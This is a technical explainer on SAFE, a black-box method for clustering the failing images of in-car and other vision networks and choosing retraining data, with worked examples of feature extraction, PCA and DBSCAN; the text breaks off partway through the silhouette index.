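# Finding and retraining away the failures of image-recognition networks without access to their internals

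## What a black-box failure analysis can see, and the steps it follows

An image-recognition network is a program that takes a picture and returns a label or a measurement. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of internal values, called weights, which training adjusts. The network's errors tend to cluster. For example, a network that handles most faces correctly may fail on most faces with one eye hidden. Black-box failure analysis is a family of methods for finding these clusters from the network's input pictures and its answers, without examining the weights. Engineers use the results to judge how dangerous the failures are and to choose new training pictures.

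Suppose a carmaker buys a head-pose network from a supplier and cannot inspect its internals. The network assigns each picture from a cabin camera to one of nine driver poses, such as "straight", "turned left" or "reclined". The carmaker tests it on 2,825 pictures whose correct pose is known, and it gets 1,580 wrong. These figures come from a real network on which Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues tested SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), the best-documented black-box method for analysing such failures, in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022; journal version April 2023). The group, based mainly at the University of Luxembourg, worked with IEE, a maker of in-car sensors. It wanted a black-box method because companies often outsource the development of their networks, which leaves the engineers who must analyse the failures without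 access to the internals.

The carmaker wants to know what the 1,580 pictures have in common, whether that feature causes the failures, and whether more training would remove them.

### Accuracy and failure

Engineers train a network on a set of pictures labeled with the correct answers, called the training set. They then run it on a separate labeled set, called the test set. Accuracy is the share of pictures the network gets right. The head-pose network got 1,580 of 2,825 pictures wrong, so its accuracy is 44.07%. The network under test is the one whose errors engineers are analyzing, and a failing image is a picture it gets wrong.

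The head-pose network does classification, meaning it picks one answer from a fixed list. Other networks do numeric prediction, returning quantities such as the pixel positions of the corners of a mouth. A predicted position is almost never exactly right, so somebody has to set a tolerance. For a network that locates 27 points on a face, IEE's engineers suggested counting a picture as a failure if the average error exceeds four pixels. This rule can miss a large error at a single point. If 26 points are each off by 2 pixels and the last one by 50, the average is 102 / 27, about 3.8 pixels, and the picture passes.

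### Outputs, confidence scores and internals

A buyer may get only the network's final outputs, such as the label "turned left" for a picture. With somewhat more access, the buyer also gets confidence scores, such as 0.55 for "turned left" and 0.40 for "straight", which show that the answer was a close call. Full access includes the internals: the weights, the activity of individual neurons, and the gradients, which measure how the output would change if a weight or pixel changed slightly.

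Writers on AI auditing define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts output probabilities as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has the logs and settings of a deployed system but not its weights. The 2024 paper also adds "outside-the-box" access, which matters for retraining because it covers knowledge of how the developer built the system, including its code, documentation and training data.

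*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, which reveals only a system's final outputs, as the minimum an auditor should have. Black-box results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, and one procedure can serve many systems because it doesn't depend on their internals. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that this access is not enough. Evaluators cannot test all possible inputs, their conclusions depend on which inputs they happened to pick, and they cannot study the parts of a system separately.

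The carmaker's 1,580 failures are facts about the delivered network, whatever is inside it. But if no driver in the test set wears sunglasses, the analysis cannot reveal failures caused by sunglasses. It can also be impossible to tell which part of a car's system caused an error. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes a design at IEE in which one network finds the eyes so that the system can crop them out, and two more classify the direction of gaze, one per eye. A buyer who receives only the final direction cannot tell whether an error came from the crop or a classifier. The SAFE studies avoid this problem by testing each network alone. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) leaves tests of the whole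 system to future work.

### The six steps of SAFE

SAFE is based on the assumption that if many failing images look alike in some way, that similarity probably has something to do with the failure. To compare images, SAFE uses a feature extractor, a separate network already trained on general photographs, which turns each image into a vector, or list of numbers. The engineer has full access to the feature extractor, so this step doesn't require access to the internals of the network being analyzed.

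1. Cluster the failures. The feature extractor turns each failing image into a vector, and an algorithm groups images with similar vectors. Each group is a failure cluster, a candidate for one cause (the SAFE papers call it a "root cause cluster").
2. Inspect. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster, works out what they share and judges the danger.
3. Gather new images. The engineer collects or simulates a fresh pool of pictures, the improvement set, usually without labels.
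4. Select. SAFE picks the pool images that lie closest to the failure clusters. These form the selected set, or "unsafe set" in the SAFE papers.
5. Label. People attach the correct answer to each selected image, unless a simulator has already supplied it.
6. Retrain. The network trains again on the original training set plus the selected set.

The analysis needs only the network's final outputs to start. Someone runs the test set and compares each output with the correct answer to find which images failed. After that, steps 1 to 5 do not use the network under test at all. In *SAFE*, which describes the software, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) point out that the safety analysis needs only the failing images, and they suggest that someone might one day offer it as an online service. Selection also needs the test accuracy, which helps set how many images to pick. No step uses confidence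 scores. HUDD, the group's earlier method, does need internals, because it compares images by how much individual neurons contribute to the output.

Because SAFE doesn't use the internals of the network under test, it clusters images by features from a feature extractor and uses the network only to identify which images failed. Two images can therefore end up in the same cluster because both are dimly lit, even if the network failed on them for unrelated reasons.

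Retraining requires more than black-box access because it changes the network's weights. SAFE's version also mixes in the original training set, to keep the network from getting worse on pictures it used to handle. Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, changing the weights requires white-box access and obtaining the training data requires outside-the-box access. A carmaker with neither can carry out five of the six steps and must then send its labelled pictures to the supplier. Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate form of access, in which an outsider can run any process on a system but cannot copy its weights. A supplier could let a customer retrain on those terms. The SAFE group faced a mild form of the same problem. It repeated the initial training of other networks ten times to see how much the results varied, but could not do this for the face-landmark network because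 IEE had supplied it already trained, together with its failing images.

### Failure regions and two meanings of "cause"

A failure region is a part of the space of possible images where the network fails often. Faces with one eye hidden would be an example. The term refers to a set of images, not an area of pixels within one image.

Average accuracy can almost completely hide a failure region, a group of similar inputs on which a network often fails. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of UnityEyes, a simulator that draws pictures of eyes with the head at horizontal angles between 160 and 220 degrees. Very few pictures fall at the two extremes, where one eye is barely visible, so a gaze network can score well overall and still be unsafe whenever the driver turns their head. The group's gaze network has an accuracy of 95.95% on 132,630 test images. If 1,000 of those images showed an extreme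 turn and the network failed on 600 of them, it would fail 60% of the time in that region, but repairing all 600 failures would raise accuracy only to 96.40%, because they make up just 0.45% of the test set. Scattered repairs elsewhere could raise accuracy by the same amount while leaving the region as bad as before.

The SAFE group's papers use "root cause" in two senses. In their 2023 comparison of clustering methods, Attaoui and colleagues look for root causes among the characteristics of the input images. Their example is a network that checks whether a car seat is occupied and fails on child seats with a bag in them. Fahmy and colleagues start from a stricter definition, in which a root cause is a source of a defect whose removal reduces or eliminates the defect. Their example is a network that labels most female doctors as nurses. The failing images share long hair, but the error comes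 from a severe gender imbalance in the training set, so identifying long hair describes the failing images well without showing how to fix the network.

Clusters deliver causes in the images. The matching fault in the network or its data takes further work, and clusters that look equally tidy can call for quite different repairs:

- In some head-pose clusters the head sits near the border between two classes, and the training set has no images close to that border. More training images are the obvious remedy.
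- The gaze network has eight output classes, all of them directions around the edge, such as "top left" or "bottom centre". One cluster consists of eyes looking at the middle, for which no class exists. New pictures under the eight old labels cannot help, and somebody has to add a class.
- In other head-pose clusters one eye is out of view. Retraining may help, or the picture may simply not contain enough information, in which case a second camera, which Attaoui and colleagues mention as a countermeasure, would do more than any training.

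An unsuitable architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the network's layers, is even harder to recognise from outside. SAFE recommends first inspecting the clusters for major faults, such as a missing class, then retraining, and then changing the architecture if accuracy does not rise enough. The paper states that SAFE has no mechanism for determining the underlying cause automatically. With final outputs alone, the carmaker can establish that its network often fails when an eye is hidden, but the reason remains a conjecture until somebody changes the data or the network and the failures go away.

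### The six networks

Attaoui and colleagues tested SAFE on the same six networks that the group had used for HUDD. Four perform tasks that IEE was developing for cars, and the other two work on public collections of photographs.

| Network | Task | Data source | Training images | Test images | Initial accuracy | Failing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | Gaze direction, eight classes | UnityEyes simulator | 61,063 | 132,630 | 95.95% | 5,371 |
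| OC | Eye open or closed | UnityEyes simulator | 1,704 | 4,232 | 88.03% | 506 |
| HPD | Head pose, nine classes | IEE simulator (Blender) | 16,013 | 2,825 | 44.07% | 1,580 |
| FLD | Positions of 27 face landmarks (numeric prediction) | IEE simulator (Blender) | 16,013 | 2,825 | 44.99% | 1,554 |
| TS | Type of traffic sign | TrafficSigns photographs | 29,416 | 12,631 | 81.65% | 2,317 |
| OD | Eyeglasses worn or not | CelebA photographs | 7,916 | 5,276 | 84.12% | 838 |

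OD stands for "object detection", and the only object it detects is a pair of glasses. FLD uses an Hourglass architecture, and the other five networks use AlexNet, a standard design for image classification. A public replication package contains the group's notebooks and data, 3.9 GB in all.

Besides making images easy to produce, a simulator records the settings behind each one, such as the angle of the head or the position of the lamp, and the group could check its clusters against those settings. The traffic signs and celebrity portraits have no such record, so evidence on whether clusters match the causes of failures comes mostly from artificial faces and eyes.

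HPD and FLD stand out for their poor accuracy, and the papers disagree about how the HPD data were split. Fahmy and colleagues report that HPD reached 94.45% accuracy on its training images but 44.07% on its test images. They attribute the gap largely to the faces, because they built the training set from six three-dimensional face models and the test set from a different one. Attaoui and colleagues write that they split the data at random, yet their table has the same set sizes and test accuracy. The gap of 50 percentage points fits Fahmy and colleagues' account much better, since a random split would have put the same faces in both sets.

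If that account is right, every test picture shows the same unfamiliar face, and that unfamiliarity plausibly contributed to a large share of the 1,580 failures. This would expose a limit of the whole approach. Clustering separates failing images by their differences, so it cannot isolate a feature they all share. The engineer would find clusters for a hidden eye and for a borderline angle, but none for a face that was new to the network.

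In a worked example, Attaoui and colleagues give the head-pose network, HPD, an accuracy of 88.03%, but that is OC's figure in their table. HPD failed on 1,580 of 2,825 images, so its accuracy was 44.07%. Guessing at random among the nine poses would be right about 11% of the time, so the network had learned something, but it was far too inaccurate to use in a car. Retraining later improved HPD and FLD the most. These two networks had the most room to improve, so their gains are a poor guide to what a carmaker could expect from a network that is already 96% accurate.

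## Collecting failures and turning images into feature vectors

SAFE starts from a folder of images that the network got wrong. Which images are in the folder depends on whether the labels are correct and, for networks that predict numbers, on the chosen error tolerance. For FLD, the face-landmark network, the tolerance is an average of four pixels.

### How the tolerance changes the failures

Suppose a landmark network's test set contains 100 faces with one eye hidden, with average errors between 6 and 12 pixels, and 400 dimly lit faces, with average errors spread evenly between 3 and 5 pixels. With a tolerance of three pixels, all 500 of these faces fail and go into the folder. At four pixels, the hidden-eye faces and half the dim ones fail, so the folder holds 300 images, two thirds of them dim. At five pixels, only the 100 hidden-eye faces are left, and no later step can reveal that the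 network performs poorly in dim light. An engineer who is unsure of the tolerance can run the analysis at two values and see which groups appear in only one.

An ambiguous threshold can change which images count as failures. Attaoui and colleagues include a network that predicts a car's steering angle in their comparison of 99 clustering pipelines. They count a failure when the squared error is above "0.18 radian (10.3°)". Since 0.18 radians equals 10.3 degrees, the wording suggests a limit on the error itself. But if the program compares the squared error with 0.18, the real limit is the square root of 0.18, about 0.42 radians or 24 degrees, and the analysis leaves out every error between 10 and 24 degrees.

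Another network in the same study marks the positions of cars in a street scene. An image counts as a failure if at least one predicted position is more than 10 pixels from the true one. Images of crowded streets therefore fail more often, even if the network is no worse at locating each car. If each car has an independent 5% chance of error, an image of one car fails 5% of the time and an image of ten cars about 40%. A cluster of failures on busy streets could result from this rule alone. The rule as written also ignores cars that the network misses, since they have no predicted position.

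Classifiers also have a hidden tolerance, because someone chose the borders between classes. Fahmy and colleagues label an eye "top centre" if its gaze angle is between 67.5 and 112.5 degrees. If the true angle is 68 degrees and the network predicts the neighbouring class, "top left", the image counts as a failure, just as it would if the prediction were "bottom right". Near misses like this make up much of the gaze network's failure set. Attaoui and colleagues' counts of failing images close to one of the eight borders add up to 4,766, out of 5,371 failing images in all. If "close" means within a quarter of a class's 45-degree width, those border zones cover half the circle but contain 89% of the failures.

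### Wrong labels

A wrong label can put an image in the folder of failures even though the network classified it correctly. It can also hide a real failure, if the network makes the same mistake as the person who labelled the image.

The more accurate the network, the more the analysis depends on careful labelling, because label errors make up a larger share of the collected failures. If 1% of 10,000 photographs are mislabelled at random, a network that is 96% accurate answers about 9,600 correctly, but about 96 of those answers count as failures because the label is wrong. Only about 400 of its answers are really wrong, so label errors make up nearly a fifth of the collected failures. HPD, the head-pose network, is 44% accurate, so it would have about 44 false failures among 5,600 real ones, which is under 1%.

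Simulators avoid manual labelling mistakes because a program calculates each label from the settings used to generate the image. The formula can still be wrong. The eyes looking at the middle, mentioned earlier, received one of eight edge labels because the formula had no ninth class for them. Systematic errors like these tend to form a visible cluster, while randomly mislabelled images look like ordinary ones and scatter across all the clusters.

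### From a picture to 512 numbers

SAFE extracts features with VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. SAFE does not train the network further.

VGG-16 accepts only 224 × 224 pixel images, so the first step is to shrink the picture. This reduces a 640 × 480 colour picture from 921,600 numbers (three colour values per pixel) to 150,528, about a sixth as many. The width shrinks more than the height, so a round iris becomes a third taller than it is wide. This distortion does little harm if it is the same for every picture. The loss of detail is more serious, because a six-pixel gap between the eyelids shrinks to fewer than three pixels, and whether an eye counts as open can depend on that gap.

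Attaoui and colleagues write that they shrink images with "reshape", a function of the Python library NumPy. But they note in a footnote that this function keeps the total number of elements unchanged, so it cannot turn 921,600 numbers into 150,528. Some other function must have done the resizing, and anyone repeating the work should check the published notebook instead of following the text.

The small picture then passes through VGG-16's convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of filters, which are 3 × 3 grids of weights, over its input. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the value underneath and adds up the nine results. A filter whose three columns are −1, 0 and 1 detects edges between dark and light. On a patch whose columns have brightness 10, 10 and 200, each row gives −10 + 200 = 190, and the total is 570. On an evenly grey patch, the total is zero. Later layers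 apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to corners, then textures, then parts of objects. Three 3 × 3 layers in a row cover a 7 × 7 area of their input with 27 weights per channel, while a single 7 × 7 filter would have 49.

Between groups of layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height. After five of these steps, the result is a 7 × 7 grid with 512 filter outputs at each position.

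SAFE turns each image into 512 numbers, but the paper describes the last step inconsistently. In one passage, SAFE flattens the final grid, which would give 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers. In another, it takes the output of the second-last fully connected layer, which has 4,096 numbers in the standard VGG-16. SAFE most likely gets 512 by reducing each filter's 49 outputs to a single value, such as their average. That would record how strongly a pattern appears in the image but mostly discard where it appears.

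### Why distance tracks visual similarity

SAFE compares two images by the Euclidean distance between their vectors, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose vectors had only three numbers. If image A is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), B is (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) and C is (0.1, 0.9, 0.5), then A is 0.14 from B and 1.14 from C, so A and B are candidates for the same cluster.

Comparing raw pixels this way works badly, because moving a face slightly to one side changes almost every pixel along its edges. To recognise the same object in thousands of different photographs, VGG-16 had to learn features that change little when the object moves a bit or the background varies. Pictures that share many visual patterns therefore usually get similar vectors. This isn't guaranteed, because VGG-16 was trained to name objects correctly, not to give similar images similar vectors. Attaoui and colleagues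 looked at clusters to check whether their images were visually consistent.

Training on ImageNet also affects which differences the vectors preserve. A network can tell a dog from a bus without detecting a five-degree change in gaze. Attaoui and colleagues expect SAFE to work better on objects that ImageNet covers, and they write that its classes include cars, faces and eyes. The standard list of 1,000 classes includes cars but has no class for faces or eyes. Faces do appear in many of the photographs, and SAFE's clusters of faces look sensible, so the missing classes don't make SAFE unusable, but they are a reason to be careful with images unlike everyday photographs, such as thermal images.

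The SAFE experiments also used tightly cropped images, such as a single head or traffic sign. The group acknowledges that cropping may make the task easier. In a full street scene, the buildings and trees could affect the vector more than the pedestrian the network missed does.

### HUDD: comparing what the network used

HUDD, the group's earlier method, measures how much each neuron contributes to an output with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing the output back through the network. The network first processes the image as usual, while the program records each neuron's activation, meaning the strength of its output. The program then takes the score of the class the network chose and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to how much each neuron contributed. Fahmy and colleagues give the rule, which in simplified notation is:

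Rᵢ = Σₖ (zᵢₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) × Rₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k in the higher layer, Rᵢ is the relevance passed down to neuron i, and zᵢₖ is the contribution of i to k. In an ordinary linear layer, zᵢₖ is the activation of i multiplied by the weight of its connection to k, with negative weights set to zero.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 10 receives input from three others. The first has activation 3 and weight 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. The second has activation 1 and weight 0.5, so it contributes 0.5. The third has a negative weight and contributes nothing. The relevance is divided in proportion to these contributions, so the three neurons receive 7.5, 2.5 and 0. Repeating this down to the pixels shows which parts of the picture contributed to the answer. In one gaze example, those parts were the pupil and part of the eyelid.

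The relevance scores of all the neurons in a layer form a heatmap, and HUDD makes one per layer for every failing image. It works with internal layers because they can leave out irrelevant parts of the input, such as the background. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Rescale the heatmaps to a common range, because scores in different layers have different sizes.
2. For each layer, calculate the Euclidean distance between the heatmaps of every pair of failing images. The gaze network's 5,371 failures make 14.4 million pairs.
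3. Group the images by hierarchical agglomerative clustering. Every image starts as its own cluster, and the program keeps merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. It picks the number of clusters at the point where further splitting stops helping much.
4. Keep the layer whose clusters are tightest on average.

This gives HUDD a more direct link to the failure than SAFE has, but HUDD needs relevance propagation written for each type of layer in the network.

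Heatmap distances can also be noisy. One convolutional layer of AlexNet has a heatmap of 169 × 256 = 43,264 scores. If two images differ by a meaningless 0.01 at every score, the squared differences add up to 4.3, which is more than the 4 added by four neurons that differ by the maximum of 1. Attaoui and colleagues mention this noise as a possible source of imprecise clusters, because only a small share of a layer's neurons may matter for a given error.

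### Time and memory

The same paper compares the computing resources needed to extract features with those needed to make heatmaps. It measures both on the improvement sets, not the failing images.

| Network | SAFE, seconds | HUDD, seconds | SAFE, MB | HUDD, MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD (gaze) | 176 | 3,920 | 74.2 | 78,641 |
| OC (eye open or closed) | 160 | 958 | 4.1 | 3,551 |
| HPD (head pose) | 161 | 1,294 | 1.6 | 8,839 |
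| FLD (face landmarks) | 210 | 1,883 | 0.82 | 11,981 |
| OD (eyeglasses) | 149 | 1,059 | 13.2 | 5,989 |
| TS (traffic signs) | 152 | 2,335 | 1.6 | 16,744 |

For the gaze network, SAFE took about three minutes and HUDD about 65. An hour of computing matters little in a safety project, so the difference in memory is more important. HUDD's heatmaps took up about 79 GB, more than the computer's 32 GB of working memory. SAFE's features took up 74 MB, because a compression step reduces each image to 256 numbers.

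SAFE's times barely change between networks, although the memory its features need varies ninetyfold. Much of the time may therefore be spent on fixed work, such as loading VGG-16. If so, SAFE's speed advantage would be larger for bigger collections. The table may also understate HUDD's running time, because it omits the remaining steps on the grounds that they took a few seconds. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the group says it could not repeat HUDD ten times because the distances between heatmaps took so long to compute.

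### Similar appearance and similar failure

The most serious objection to SAFE, raised earlier, is that images may share a cluster because they look alike rather than because they fail for the same reason. Suppose a head-pose network fails on twenty dim pictures, ten because the driver's hand covers the mouth and ten because the head pose is close to the border between two classes. If dimness dominates the feature vectors, SAFE may put all twenty in one cluster, and the engineer will wrongly conclude that the lighting caused the failures.

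*ProbeLLM* (2026), which groups the failures of language models, makes it a central requirement that the groups reflect how a model fails and not just what the input is about. It therefore includes the model's output and the verdict on that output in the vector. An engineer with black-box access to an image network could similarly add the wrongly predicted class to the 512 features. This would help separate hidden-eye faces that the network called "straight" from those it called "reclined". The engineer would have to choose how much weight to give the predicted class, since too much would sort the images by that class alone.

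Attaoui and colleagues point out that heatmaps work poorly when the cause of a failure affects the whole image, such as blur, noise or darkness. If one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another has a shadow on the eyes, different pixels may determine the network's two answers, and HUDD may separate the images even though blur caused both failures. A general feature extractor is more likely to group them, because blur changes texture across the whole image.

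In the group's comparison of pipelines, this advantage could affect most of the test cases. The researchers planted known causes of failure in images that the networks had handled correctly, making 29 combinations of network and cause. Of these, 24 involved noise, blur, darkness or a change of scale, which alter the whole image. Pre-trained extractors generally produced purer clusters than heatmaps did, meaning clusters with fewer images from other causes. On failures that the researchers had not planted, however, a pipeline using HUDD's heatmaps had the highest purity, at 92%, against 87% for the recommended VGG-16 pipeline, although the VGG-16 pipeline found more of the known causes. An engineer with access to the internals would have good reason to run both.

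### Other extractors trained on ImageNet

SAFE's authors chose VGG-16 largely for cost. It produces 512 numbers per image, compared with 1,024 for MobileNet and 2,048 for ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, and it runs faster than the 19-layer VGG-19. The later comparison tested VGG-16 against three other networks trained on ImageNet:

- ResNet-50 has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, which makes very deep networks easier to train.
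- Inception-V3 splits large filters into smaller ones to save computation.
- Xception has 71 layers and takes slightly larger pictures, 299 × 299 pixels, so it loses less detail in resizing.

All four networks appeared in at least one of the best pipelines. Which one the group chose mattered less than whether it fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on pictures from the task. To fine-tune, the group copied each network, gave it a new output layer for the task's classes, froze the early layers that respond to edges and textures, and trained the rest for up to 100 rounds. Fine-tuning made the clusters worse. According to the group, it made the extractor better at telling apart ordinary poses or gaze directions but erased general features that would have revealed something new, such as a washing machine on the back seat.

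Autoencoders, which are networks that compress a picture into a short vector and then try to rebuild the picture from it, also gave disappointing results. The vector can serve as a set of features, and the training needs no labels. But Attaoui and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the normal training images, which did not teach them to preserve unfamiliar details. An autoencoder may drop skin colour, for example, because it adds little to the reconstruction. The supplier of a black-box network also may not give the customer the training images.

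### DINO and CLIP

Newer extractors learn without ImageNet's object labels. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to give each image and its caption similar vectors. Meta's DINO models learned from images alone, which is called self-supervised learning. The training method affects which images get similar vectors.

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) looked for pairs of images whose similarity was above 0.8 in one model, CLIP or DINO, and below 0.5 in the other. CLIP tended to give high similarity to images that showed the same type of object or contained the same written words, even if the style or setting differed. DINO put more weight on visual resemblance. In an analysis of driver photographs, CLIP might therefore be good at grouping people who wear sunglasses, while DINO might be better at grouping heads at the same angle.

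Other comparisons also show that which images count as similar depends partly on the extractor. In *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025), DINOv2 captured some groups of images that CLIP failed to distinguish. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) measured how far artificially altered pictures were from real ones under the same conditions. Among six ways of altering them, OpenAI's image generator came closest to the real pictures by CLIP's distances, while Qwen's came closest by DINOv3's distances on the same set of pictures.

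Image preparation also differs. In *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026), which tests telling near-identical objects apart, the DINOv2 extractor shrinks the short side of a picture to 256 pixels and then crops a 224 × 224 square. This avoids the squashing in SAFE but discards about a third of the width of a 640 × 480 picture. If the crop is central, it removes a pedestrian at the far left or right edge before feature extraction.

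CLIP is already common in research on error slices, another term for failure regions. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) follows earlier work in using it for the main experiments. Older extractors are still useful, though. The same paper also found coherent groups of celebrity portraits with an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on labels, and *CAFD* (2026) uses VGG-16 features to sort failures into distinct faults.

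The most direct recent test of a CLIP-type model is *Beyond Benchmarks*, by Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at a Dutch defence research group. They tried to group the errors of classifiers for dog breeds and military vehicles. The largest object in a picture tends to dominate its vector, so huskies end up near huskies whatever the weather. To correct for this, they subtract each class's average vector from the vectors of its pictures. Suppose huskies average (8, 1) and terriers average (2, 1), and in snow a husky is (8, 4) and a terrier is (2, 4). The two snowy pictures are 6 apart at first, but after subtraction both are (0, 3), which reflects the snow they share. The average should come from a broad sample of the class. If it came only from failing huskies, and most of those stood in snow, the subtraction would remove the feature the engineer is looking for.

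In dog images, the method found disturbances that the researchers had added, such as artificial snow or blacked-out strips. It grouped images of military vehicles by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different clusters overlapped. The researchers had expected difficulty with these vehicles because they are rare in the extractor's training data and their backgrounds vary less. They conclude that the results do not yet justify fully automatic analysis. For one set of vehicle images, they used a single CLIP-type model as both classifier and extractor. This is convenient, but if the model confuses two kinds of vehicle, its feature vectors may place them together for the same reason.

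The evidence for replacing VGG-16 with DINO or CLIP in SAFE is therefore mostly indirect. A carmaker can compare the extractors with a small test on its own pictures. It can take fifty blurred faces and fifty with one eye hidden, extract their features with each candidate, and count how often an image's nearest neighbours share its condition. An extractor that fails to group the blurred faces in this test is unlikely to group them among 1,580 unexplained failures.

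## Grouping the failing images into clusters

After feature extraction, the carmaker has 1,580 failing images and a vector of 512 numbers for each. SAFE shortens these vectors and then groups them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds places where many vectors lie close together. The engineer doesn't have to choose the number of groups, which helps because nobody knows in advance how many causes of failure there are.

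### Shortening the vectors

Many of the 512 features are unrelated to why a particular image failed, and they can add noise to the distances, as happens with HUDD's heatmaps. SAFE therefore reduces the 512 features to 256 with principal component analysis (PCA).

PCA finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. It keeps the first directions and drops the rest. Suppose two features usually rise and fall together, so most images lie near a diagonal line. Images at (2, 2), (6, 6) and (5, 3) lie 2.8, 8.5 and 5.7 units along that line, so one number can describe each image instead of two. But the third image also lies 1.4 units to the side of the line, and that distance is lost.

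Because PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, it tends to lose features that only a few images have. A feature that equals 1 in ten of the 1,580 images and 0 in the rest has a variance of about 0.006, while one that equals 1 in half of the images and 0 in the rest has a variance of 0.25, about forty times as much.

In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) tried several ways of shortening the vectors. PCA and UMAP gave clusters of similar quality, and the group chose PCA because it was much faster and removes correlations between features. Removing correlations has limited benefit, because redundant features still get extra weight. If three features all measure darkness, PCA merges them into one component with three times the variance, so darkness still counts three times in the squared distance.

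The group chose 256 components after trying every power of two from 2 to 256 and scoring the resulting clusters. This test did not include all 512 features, so it is not evidence that shortening the vectors was better or worse than keeping them whole. A carmaker with only 100 failing images would need a smaller number, because PCA cannot produce more components than there are images.

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) preserves neighbourhoods rather than variance. It links each image to its nearest neighbours in the full feature space, then arranges the images on a new map, often with only two dimensions, so that linked images end up close together. It judges closeness relative to how far apart the images in each region are, so density on the map is a poor guide to density in the original features. For example, if the images in one group are 0.1 apart and those in another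 are 1.0 apart, UMAP may draw both groups about equally tight.

This distortion can help, because DBSCAN applies one density threshold to all the images and would otherwise miss the looser group. This may partly explain why UMAP with DBSCAN did best in the later comparison of 99 pipelines. But UMAP can also pull unrelated outliers into something that looks like a group.

In that comparison, Attaoui and colleagues used 10 components for PCA and two dimensions for UMAP. They based both choices on the head-pose network, HPD, so neither is a safe default for other images. They also say SAFE reduces 2,048 features to 100, but that cannot be right for VGG-16, which produces only 512.

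### How DBSCAN forms clusters

Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996), in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*, introduced DBSCAN. It has two settings, a distance ε (epsilon) and a minimum number of images, MinPts. Together they divide the images into three types:

- A core point has at least MinPts images within distance ε.
- A border point has fewer, but lies within ε of a core point.
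- A noise point is neither, and belongs to no cluster.

*DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited* (Schubert, Sander and colleagues, 2017) makes clear that MinPts includes the image itself, so a MinPts of 9 requires eight other images. The SAFE paper's definition of a core point treats ε as the radius of the neighbourhood, as the original algorithm does, although the paper calls it the diameter in places. Taking "diameter" literally would halve the search distance.

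The algorithm then works through the images:

1. Take an image without a label and find every image within ε of it.
2. If there are fewer than MinPts, label the image as noise for now and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, start a new cluster and add all the neighbours.
4. Check each added image in turn. If it is also a core point, add its neighbours too. If not, keep it as a border point and add nothing further from it.
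5. When there is nothing left to add, the cluster is complete. Go back to step 1.

Here are ten failing images with only two features each, grouped with ε = 1 and MinPts = 3.

| Image | Features | Images within distance 1 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | A, B, C | Core |
| B | (1, 2) | A, B, D | Core |
| C | (2, 1) | A, C, D | Core |
| D | (2, 2) | B, C, D, E | Core |
| E | (3, 2) | D, E | Border |
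| F | (6, 6) | F, G, H | Core |
| G | (6, 7) | F, G | Border |
| H | (7, 6) | F, H | Border |
| I | (8, 1) | I | Noise |
| J | (8, 3) | J | Noise |

DBSCAN starts with A, which is a core point, and adds B and C. It then adds D, a neighbour of B, and E, a neighbour of D. E has only one neighbour besides itself, so the first cluster stops there, with five images. DBSCAN then starts a second cluster from F and adds G and H. I and J have no neighbours within distance 1 and remain noise. If DBSCAN had looked at G before F, it would have labelled G as noise, then moved it into the cluster on reaching F.

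A and E are 2.2 apart, more than twice ε, but they share a cluster because a chain of close neighbours connects them. DBSCAN can therefore find long or curved clusters. In a set of driver photographs, a chain could link a head turned 10 degrees to one turned 60 degrees through small steps, and the images at the two ends might need different remedies.

### How SAFE chooses ε and MinPts

To set ε, SAFE measures the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances from smallest to largest and looks for the bend where they start to rise sharply. For the ten images, the sorted distances are eight 1s followed by two 2s, which belong to I and J, each other's nearest neighbours. The later study locates the bend by drawing a straight line from the first value to the last and finding where the curve is furthest from it. The gap is largest at the eighth image, where the line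 is at 1.78 and the curve is at 1, so ε is 1.

Ester and colleagues used a slightly different curve, the distance from each image to its k-th nearest neighbour. Every image whose distance is at or below the chosen ε then has at least k neighbours, which ties ε to MinPts. SAFE's curve guarantees only one neighbour. In a worked run on HPD, SAFE set ε to 0.9 and MinPts to 9, and an image with one neighbour 0.9 away may well not have the eight it needs to be a core point. This may explain why only 22% of HPD's failing images were core points in the median run. Near-duplicates, such as consecutive video frames, would worsen the problem by making nearest-neighbour distances very small. An engineer who wants a MinPts of 9 can instead plot the distance to the eighth-nearest neighbour.

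With ε fixed, SAFE runs DBSCAN with several values of MinPts and keeps the one with the highest silhouette index, a score for how compact and well separated the clusters are. For one image, the standard formula is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

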